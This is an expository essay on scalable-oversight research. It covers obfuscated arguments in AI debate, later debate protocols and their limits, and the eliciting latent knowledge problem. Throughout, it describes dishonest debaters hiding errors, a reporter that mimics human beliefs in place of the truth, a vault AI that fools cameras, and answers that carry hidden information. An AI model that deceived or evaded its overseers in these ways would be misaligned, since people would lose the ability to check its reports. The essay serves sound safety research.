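The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but is supposed to have no way of telling which. Strictly, one factor of RSA-2048 must be below its square root and the other above it, so one false claim can be identified. The difficulty arises if the argument concerns only the smaller factor and X divides the range below the square root. Someone who could always tell which side of X the smaller factor was on could find it by halving the range about a thousand times. That would solve a problem whose difficulty much of the world's encryption has relied on. An honest debater who guesses has practically no chance of finding the factor.

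The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its two steps must be wrong but that it is too hard to tell which. As the debaters expand each argument into smaller steps, a judge who checks one step will always find it correct if it comes from the honest argument, and almost always if it comes from the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on a search nobody can carry out. One commenter asked why the judge could not check every step of the honest argument, which is probably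 feasible in this case because the proof is fairly short. The physics arguments worried Barnes and Christiano more because no such obvious difference separated the honest argument from the dishonest one.

### What bounded debaters can settle

They concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only conclusions that could be verified with the same amount. If the debaters run in polynomial time, these are the problems in the class MA, named after Merlin, who supplies proofs, and Arthur, who checks them. For a problem in MA, every true "yes" answer has a polynomial-length proof that will very probably convince a polynomial-time checker that can make random choices. The checker will very probably reject any attempt to prove a false "yes". Theorists believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE, let alone NEXP.

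In practice, an argument must therefore be either short enough for the debaters to write out in full, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many errors, so that random checks would find one. A short argument may not need a complicated debate, because each debater could write it all out and a model trained to imitate a human checker could examine every step. People could still verify far more than they could unaided, but not the exponentially large arguments that the earlier theorems had seemed to allow. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments within these limits.

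They wrote that the problem might be "an important quantitative limitation", but did not prove that debate is impossible. They stated the MA conclusion as part of the analogy with complexity theory, and reported only that they had found no fix. Later researchers looked for one, for example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025).

The experimental evidence was also limited. In April 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that the team had not robustly shown that people can produce such arguments at will. They had written several, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could do it well. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, noted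 that researchers already knew of the problem in theory and that the new examples showed it arising in practice. Shah was unsure how much trouble it would cause and thought that techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it. I think the logic example is stronger evidence than the physics debates because it shows exactly how the difficulty grows with the length of an argument, but it doesn't show how often debaters could disguise such an argument as an ordinary one.

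### Amplification and learning the prior

The problem also affects iterated amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, then use the improved model to help with harder questions. Irving and colleagues had discovered debate while trying to understand this method, and considered the two roughly equivalent in theory. In amplification, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model cannot answer. The combined answer may then be wrong, and people cannot always tell it from a sound one without working through the entire tree of smaller questions.

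One reader suggested that the honest debater open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but doubted that it would be enough. A physicist may sense, purely from experience, that one way of breaking down a problem will get messy and another will not. Debate is good at checking step-by-step reasoning, but it has no efficient way to check a hunch learned from data. In principle the debaters could argue about how well the hunch had worked on each part of the training data, but no practical system would keep that record.

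Barnes and Christiano therefore turned to how models generalise from their training data. Their main idea was "learning the prior", which Christiano had already proposed and which Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on a husky on grass. Learning the prior instead searches for written instructions that score well on both how plausible people find them before seeing the data and how well they let people label the photographs. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photographs as well as the rule about snow, but people find it far more plausible. People then use the winning instructions to label new photographs, and a network learns to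 imitate those labels. The generalisation to huskies on grass comes from human judgement, so the network only has to imitate people on the kind of photograph it will meet in use.

Barnes called this "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Instructions that contained everything a large network knows would be enormously long, hard to search for, and perhaps impossible to express in words. No person could read them all, so Barnes and Christiano hoped to use amplification or debate to help people consult them. Barnes and Christiano expected theory and machine learning experiments to be more useful for this problem than further human debates. By the time of the interview with Filan, Barnes had stopped working on debate.

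## Debate protocols built to avoid obfuscated arguments, 2021 to 2026

Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that debaters with limited computing power can settle a question only with an argument short enough to write out in full, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. Theorists have since built debate protocols for both cases, but have found none for long arguments that fail if a single step is wrong. A theorem from 2026 explains much of the difficulty.

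### Arguments written out in full

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treated human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Their two debaters, Alice and Bob, can predict what people would answer, while the judge has to ask real people. The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole solution in steps that a person could check.
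2. Bob points to a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking people at most one question.

Suppose Alice has drafted a contract and justified every clause, in 10,000 steps. Each step is simple enough for Bob to check, so he can go through them all and Alice cannot hide an error. A lawyer then has to look at only one step. The honest debater does little more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

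People often disagree, so the paper also covers human answers that vary. In one example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters and checks whether the share who find one is close to three quarters. Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long task, so the theorem also assumes that a slight change in the probabilities of the human answers changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of questions people must answer grows with the square of K. In a task of T steps, K can be as large as T, and the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

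In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. About 23 bits are enough for a computation with a million logic gates. But the paper assumes all-powerful debaters, who can find any error, however well hidden.

The main limitation of the 2023 protocol is that Alice must write out her whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, considers a model that has learned a quick method from its training data. A version of its reasoning that people can check might be as long as the data. The natural remedy is to split the argument into stages. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps that only an AI can follow, and each breaks down into 1,000 steps that a person can check. The full argument has a million steps, but if Bob picks one of the AI's steps and Alice expands only that one,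 she writes 2,000. However, Bob has to know which step to pick, and if Alice relies on steps whose answers neither of them knows, she can obfuscate again.

The post suggested letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. If she claims to know where a large number's factors lie, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the answer, so he can expose a bluff. But this requires Bob to create problems whose solutions he knows, and the post gave a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions. Finding an input that produces a prescribed kind of output is so hard that Bob cannot prepare even one solved case. A commenter added that the copy might answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that nobody knew how to make this protocol work, and promised a better one.

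### Prover-estimator debate

The better protocol appeared in June 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer ask Bob to find the error. He only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to find fault with his estimates. Each round has four moves:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
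2. She splits the claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the smaller claims.
4. Alice picks one of them as the next claim.

Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the current claim, and the score depends on how far this differs from his earlier estimate. Suppose he gave the claim 60%, and his estimates for the smaller claims imply 80%. On average, Alice gains 0.2 if she called 60% too low, loses 0.2 if she called it too high, and scores nothing if she called it about right. In the last round, people judge the claim directly, and their verdict replaces the implied probability. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's, and later rounds carry more weight. Alice also receives a small bonus at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

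Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten claims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Under the older rules Bob had to guess which one, but now he can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and say that exactly one of the ten is false, which is consistent with giving the answer no chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim for people to judge and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

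Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob always has a strategy whose estimates Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The strategy needs more computation than Alice uses, and the extra computation grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split. The main factor in this growth is about 160,000 for five claims and more than ten billion for ten, so the splits have to be small. The proof shows only that the strategy exists. It constructs the strategy by correcting Bob's estimates wherever Alice could spot an error, and each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. It is not known whether ordinary training would find such a strategy.

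An honest Alice can lose too. Suppose her correct answer rests on ten true claims. A dishonest Bob can again give each claim 90% and insist that exactly one is false. His estimate for the answer is completely wrong, yet each of his ten estimates is off by only 0.1. After two more splits of this kind, the error in each estimate is 0.001, so Alice has almost no error to point to and her argument looks from the outside just like the obfuscated one.

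The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if estimating every smaller claim to within ε of the truth guarantees an estimate of the main claim within ρ × ε of the truth. The ten-claim argument has a ρ of 10. An argument that rests on a clear majority of many studies can have a ρ of about 4, because Bob must be wrong about many studies to be wrong about the majority. His error then shrinks by at most a factor of four per round, and the weight of each round grows by the same factor, so an honest Alice comes out ahead. Setting ρ to 10 would allow the ten-claim argument too, but the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the depth. With ten claims per split, the protocol would need as many debates as there are basic claims to check.

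The protocol requires stable arguments only for true answers. If Alice's argument is false, Bob can keep her average gain from faulting his estimates near zero whether or not the argument is stable. Alice therefore loses with an unstable argument whether her answer is true or false, so the protocol rejects some true answers that both debaters know to be true.

The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and co-authored the corrected version of July 2026, which uses each claim's overall probability instead.

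### Barnes's reply

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a short account of the work, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) could show that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the comments, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, where the difficulty was to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract says that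 the protocol mitigates the problem.

Irving agreed with this assessment of what the theorem had achieved. The theorem is still an advance on 2020, when judges had no rule that accepted even the robust honest arguments without giving a dishonest debater something to gain.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first is that obfuscated arguments will prove rare, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Barnes credits Christiano with a harder case, in which a model has learned to translate without seeing any translated text and may have no compact, stable argument for its translations. The second hope is a protocol that can identify when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw quickly. Mathematicians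 can often see at once whether a proposed lemma is right, which distinguishes a long proof about primes from a list of claims about unknown factors.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theorem assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model. A stronger Alice could make arguments Bob could not defend against.

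### The 2026 protocol and its lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler rule. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random for the next round, and people judge the last claim.

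In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn the majority. Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of finding it with one random check, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

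In general, sensitivity is the smallest total weight that can be spread across the smaller claims so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. With 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, for a total of just under 4, but with 50 papers each one needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

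These chances multiply from level to level. In a debate three levels deep with a sensitivity of 4 at each level, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates on average. Over about 300 debates, he would catch it with 99% probability. Checking the whole tree would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 basic claims. With a sensitivity of 50 at each level, the minimum rate falls to one in 125,000 debates.

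The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, since bounded sensitivity and stability are equivalent. Its guarantees are stronger because they hold for every question, not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while the estimator in the 2025 protocol needs a strategy fitted to its particular opponent. Bob still only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the claims, and doesn't need to know which of them are false.

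Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose a true argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of d levels, and a checker asks m questions about human judgement. However the checker chooses its questions, there is some set of basic answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were different, and the checker has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of looking at that set. If those answers were different, the checker would usually miss the change and give the same verdict, which would now be wrong. To be right 90% of the time, it must ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions, or 52 in the example where ρ^d is 64.

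This lower bound holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. It counts both the questions that people answer and Bob's predictions of human answers, so it is compatible with the 2023 protocol, in which people answer one question but Bob checks every step.

In 2020, the evidence for obfuscation was a set of counterexamples that nobody could repair. There is now a proof that no efficient repair exists for sensitive arguments if the debate works by splitting claims, the basic questions are all different, and the debaters and judge treat human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues interpret the result to mean that progress now requires giving up the black-box assumption, which all earlier theory of debate had shared. In classical complexity theory, dropping this assumption helps enormously. A single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE,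 because the checker can use the exact definition of the computation. Nobody has such a definition of human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind it, though a weaker relaxation might be possible. Barnes's second hope may be one, since debaters who can sense where a flaw lies have information that does not come from asking about one claim at a time.

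In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) met a similar limit using one AI system instead of two. They doubted that developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. Their method lets a judge spot-check a single system's work, provided that a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle. The obstacle is again computations whose result depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues can drop the robustness condition, and need only one query, if the oracle has a known algebraic form. A database can be given such a form, but none is known for human judgement.

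### Experiments with language models

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) recounts the early experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about a reading passage may not be enough to make judges more accurate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the passage, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters and found weak effects or none.

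*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding a text from the judge is a poor substitute for a real gap in ability. Its experiments used expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. After a standard debate, weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 49.2% of the time, which is about chance. The figure rose to 62.1% when the two disagreeing models worked together to find the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. However, this method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth, while debate is supposed to work even when one of them is not.

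Other recent results are more favourable to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested programming problems and abstract puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and did not help in the other two. Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate during training to stop models from earning high marks in unintended ways. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first debater answer the critic restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without that answer. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, letting the first debater answer gave no advantage.

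Most of these experiments used language models as judges, which may make debate look worse than it is. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges.

None of this is good evidence about obfuscation. In the exchange with Barnes, Irving said that later experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Barnes argued that researchers who want to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Barnes preferred to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and to require that they reach the right answer with very high reliability. The recent results fit this explanation, because an obfuscated argument hides its error by splitting over many levels, and a debate in which rebuttals make no difference has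 not tested what happens at the second level.

Irving hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets built to provoke obfuscation. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the proof. They would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

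In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues raised a different objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Theorists had mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides, but in training the debaters must learn this from the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that opposing debaters can never learn, although cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also showed that for some problems, a learner makes only *d* mistakes in all with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20, a judge who errs in 1% of debates could leave the learner wrong about 20% of the time, ignoring constant factors. The protocols of 2025 and 2026 tolerate errors within an argument, but their theorems assume the judge's answers are correct.

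The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has been one of the main supporters of this research. Irving joined the institute from Google DeepMind as a research director in April 2024, and in 2025 it offered academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000. Its staff also co-wrote the 2026 paper on how much a judge must read. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced a move back to California for family reasons, to start a non-profit for alignment research. The corrected prover-estimator paper lists Irving's new affiliation as Resolution.

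## Counterexamples to eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 and 2022

Debate helps people judge an answer only if the debaters give reasons that people can follow. A model trained to predict what a camera will see may acquire knowledge that it uses internally but does not report, because nobody has trained it to. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train such a model to report this latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) became the main research problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new organisation that then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu.

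### The diamond and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The system's core is a predictor that takes camera footage and a proposed plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan with the highest-rated video. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so one that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a picture of it in front of the camera, can be rated as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe.

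The owners could install more cameras, but that would start an arms race with their own security system. Christiano and colleagues noted that the predictor must somehow take the rigging into account to predict what a rigged camera will show. They therefore proposed adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

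People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. The simplest plan is to have a weak AI run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious, and to reward the reporter for correct answers. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

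| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber clumsily covers the camera with a picture, then takes the diamond | A picture sliding into place | No | No |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

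The training data contain only cases like the first three, because people would mislabel cases like the fourth. The reporters give identical answers in the first three, so they score the same however many examples people collect, and nobody knows which one training would produce. If the labellers are sometimes fooled, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

A chatbot could fail in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical user who asks a language model for a superintelligent insight and is told that all problems are the fault of the people they already dislike.

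### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues looked for a better training strategy through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker describes a conceivable world in which it could produce a reporter that does well in training but later gives a false answer. The builder may reply that this world is inconsistent, or that training would still find the honest reporter there. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

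The world the breaker describes can be unlikely, but the failure must be clear. The question must concern something concrete, such as where the diamond is, and it must be evident that the predictor has the right answer. For example, the predictor might correctly predict how a fake will look on camera while the reporter answers that the real diamond is still there. The researchers had no definition of knowledge, and this rule let them work without one.

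In most of the test worlds, the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on others. A person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator takes only the video from the predictor and does the rest of its reasoning in the person's network.

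No real neural network is this simple, but Christiano and colleagues replied that a large one probably does some reasoning of this kind, along with much else. They saw no reason why the extra complexity would make it easier to train the network to be honest.

### Better training data

The first few strategies tried to find examples on which the two reporters would disagree. A person could, for instance, operate the vault and try to fool human observers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that someone might think of, and the operator exploits one. The observers think of three others, find no sign of them and conclude that nothing is wrong. The operator knows what happened and supplies the correct label, so a reporter that simulates the observers is penalized.

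But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks for all one hundred weaknesses. That reporter would get every label right and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows. This counterexample is strong because it requires only that the AI eventually know something relevant that none of the operators do, which is the situation ELK is meant for.

AI assistants could instead teach people what they are missing. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that debate or amplification would make them honest. The breaker answered that explaining a subject may take far more computing power than learning to predict it. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small adjustments, might produce a system that predicts how proteins fold long before any system could explain why they fold as they do. The reporter could then simulate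 the best-informed people that the available computing power allows, and fail on whatever those people had not yet learned.

This counterexample relies on ARC's rule that training an AI with a solution may cost only slightly more than training the same AI without it. Developers willing to spend much more might escape the counterexample. ARC imposed the rule because, if a solution cost much more, less careful competitors could build the cheaper and more dangerous system.

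The third candidate was learning the prior, which Barnes and Christiano had turned to after debate. People would adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But the best model might have no variable that corresponds to a diamond, just as a list of particle positions contains no entry for "chair". People who used it could predict every pixel and still not know how to label the videos. Christiano and colleagues called this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. They thought the real danger was a messy mismatch, in which parts of a network's reasoning match no human abstraction, rather than a neat one like that between atoms and objects.

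All three strategies judge the reporter only by its answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later proved a theorem about this kind of training. Suppose the people or programs that evaluate the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favor any particular agent among those that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally is dishonest.

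The proof assumes that the AI and the people describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without an ontology mismatch. The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. An obvious condition to drop is that training judges reporters only by their success, since a training method could also choose between two equally successful reporters by how they work internally.

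### Penalties on the reporter

Christiano and colleagues had already tried this in 2021, by adding penalties that they hoped would fall more heavily on the human simulator.

One penalty was for complexity, which should favor a translator if it needs only to locate a few concepts in the predictor, since a human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people think. But the human model has a fixed size, and translation becomes more complicated the further the predictor's concepts are from ours, so at some point simulating a person is simpler. For example, if the predictor works with physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can say how many people are in a room. Christiano and colleagues conceded that this example was not very realistic. They still thought that translation could already be complicated for existing networks,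 whose inner workings look complicated, so the counterexample can't be dismissed.

A penalty for computation time may also fail, because a translator that has to consult 10 trillion variables may take longer than a simulated person who watches one video. However, the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to work everything out from the video, and this advantage may grow with the predictor. The breaker therefore has to assume that every question in training is easy for the simulated person. To counter this, the builder would need questions that are hard for that person but that the predictor has already solved. Questions about an encrypted message would not work, because the predictor could not decrypt it either. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone would find suitable questions, and said that this counterexample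 left much more hope than the earlier ones.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considered rewarding reporters that need only the early part of the predictor's calculation. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs, while a human simulator must normally wait for the finished video. The breaker imagined a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet settled. Asked whether the diamond is safe, a reporter that says "yes" as soon as it can tell either that it is safe or that people will think so is faster than an honest one. Training would favour that shortcut if it ever saved time on the training examples.

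The next proposal used the fact that a translator works with only one predictor. If the 38th and 187th variables in its predictor together encode the diamond, the same translator attached to another predictor will produce gibberish. A human simulator uses only the video, so it works with almost any predictor, and trainers could penalise it for that. In the counterexample, the simulator first checks whether it is attached to one particular predictor and outputs nonsense if it is not. This check requires a stored description of the predictor, which makes the simulator much more complex unless the description is very short. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is simple to describe but enormous when it runs, such as a simulation of countless atoms that all obey the same few laws. This counterexample depends more than the others on an unlikely kind of model. Christiano and colleagues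 thought the penalty had significant promise when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they said was apparently the typical case.

Finally, people could compare the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but only one leaves visible signs of tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a person. The breaker replied that a reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent under every check people know how to apply. The argument was that consistency alone rarely settles what is true, and that because the checks depend on human thinking, the effort of passing them might not grow with the size of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues called this general argument "very far from watertight".

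The penalties changed their view of the problem. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any score on which the translator did better. By the time they published, several of their ideas seemed to achieve this in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure any fundamental obstacle remained. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

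### The contest

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says ARC ran the contest mostly to find people to hire. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal did not have to solve the problem. It earned at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already published, so that breaking it would require a new one. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea that it had not considered and that it found especially promising or hard to break.

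The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes, the largest being $20,000. By the end of the contest there were 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers leave out whatever people would fail to notice, so honest answers should help more. But a reporter could hide extra information in its choice of words. Some contestants blocked this by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency. The breaker then had to imagine a reporter that hides information in its answers about facts nobody can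 check, such as events on the far side of the Moon. ARC regarded this as a substantial extra assumption about the world, and gave these proposals prizes because they forced the breaker to make it.

Sam Marks, who won the largest prize of the first round, proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. For example, in a series of ten robberies, a screen showing a false picture might slide in front of the camera, twice as fast each time, until in the tenth it moves too fast to appear on film. A translator would report that the diamond is gone in all ten cases. A human simulator would report this in the first nine and then abruptly change its answer, although the tenth robbery hardly differs from the ninth. But a small change is hard to define. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its internal state but reverses the meaning, so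 an honest reporter would also change its answers suddenly.

Another proposal drew on a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest while it is simple will stay honest as it grows. Trainers would build a series of slightly better predictors and adjust the reporter only a little each time. The breaker replied that a predictor may at some point start using a completely new way of modelling the world. Translating the new part could then require a larger change to the reporter than simulating a person would. The strength of this counterexample depends on how often trained networks make such jumps, which is an empirical question.

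The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found that most contest entries explored approaches it had already considered. This is some evidence that the search had covered the natural ideas and that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is therefore hard. The evidence is weaker than the number of entries suggests, because the contestants all started from the same report and had only a few weeks. Later in 2022, ARC made the presumption of independence the central question in its approach to ELK.

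### The dispute over worst-case reasoning

Nobody has shown that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is impossible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed counterexamples and counted a strategy as broken if it failed in any world that one of them described. The value of this work depends more on whether that standard is sensible than on any single counterexample.

Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that works on AI systems of about human ability might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone could develop a replacement. They therefore wanted methods that work whatever the model learns. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study than the realistic one, because a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Even a failed search would produce partial methods and warning signs to look for in practice.

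Christiano accepted that this was not quite the worst-case analysis used in theoretical computer science, where the bad case is an exact object, such as a particular road network on which a route-finding program runs slowly. A story about an AI in the world can never be specified that completely, so the players of the game have to judge whether it is plausible.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, whom Christiano and colleagues thanked for discussions of their report, distinguished several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that an opponent is looking for weaknesses. If a misaligned AI searches for a plan that ten human reviewers will miss, it does not matter that such plans are rare. Another is that most possible outcomes are bad. A third is that a system that is safe under the worst assumption is also safe under milder ones, which is why cryptographers assume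 that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false. People may also concentrate on bad scenarios because they expect to make the most difference there.

Shlegeris thought that researchers often confuse the first two reasons, and admitted to having done so. Gradient descent does not search for ways to do harm, so if it could produce either good or bad models, what matters is how common the bad ones are, not whether any exist. Both situations occur in the vault. The system searches for plans that look good on camera, so its owners should expect it to find any flaw in the cameras. Training the reporter involves no such search for ways to deceive people. A world in which training could produce a human simulator is therefore concerning in proportion to how often training would produce one, which the breaker never has to estimate.

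The main objection to ARC's method is that it can reject a strategy that would work on nearly every system anyone builds. The penalty for working with many predictors is the clearest example, since the counterexample needs a predictor unlike any current neural network. Early experiments also suggest that real models can be easier to interpret than the ones the breaker imagines. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that simple probes of internal activity usually recovered the right answer from models trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared.

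ARC's argument from generality still holds despite this objection, because ARC never claimed that the bad worlds were likely. But generality justifies the search only while there is a reasonable chance that some method passes every test. Cryptographers can point to systems that remain secure against an eavesdropper who reads everything, whereas in 2022 ARC had no method that had withstood the breaker's counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues had based their optimism on their progress so far and on the many promising approaches still unexplored.

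## What followed the latent-knowledge counterexamples, 2022 to 2026

After its 2022 contest, ARC largely stopped looking for a way to train an honest reporter. Instead, it tried to explain why the predictor's videos show a diamond, so that it could detect when the explanation no longer applied. Other researchers set the worst case aside and tested how much hidden knowledge they could read from existing language models.

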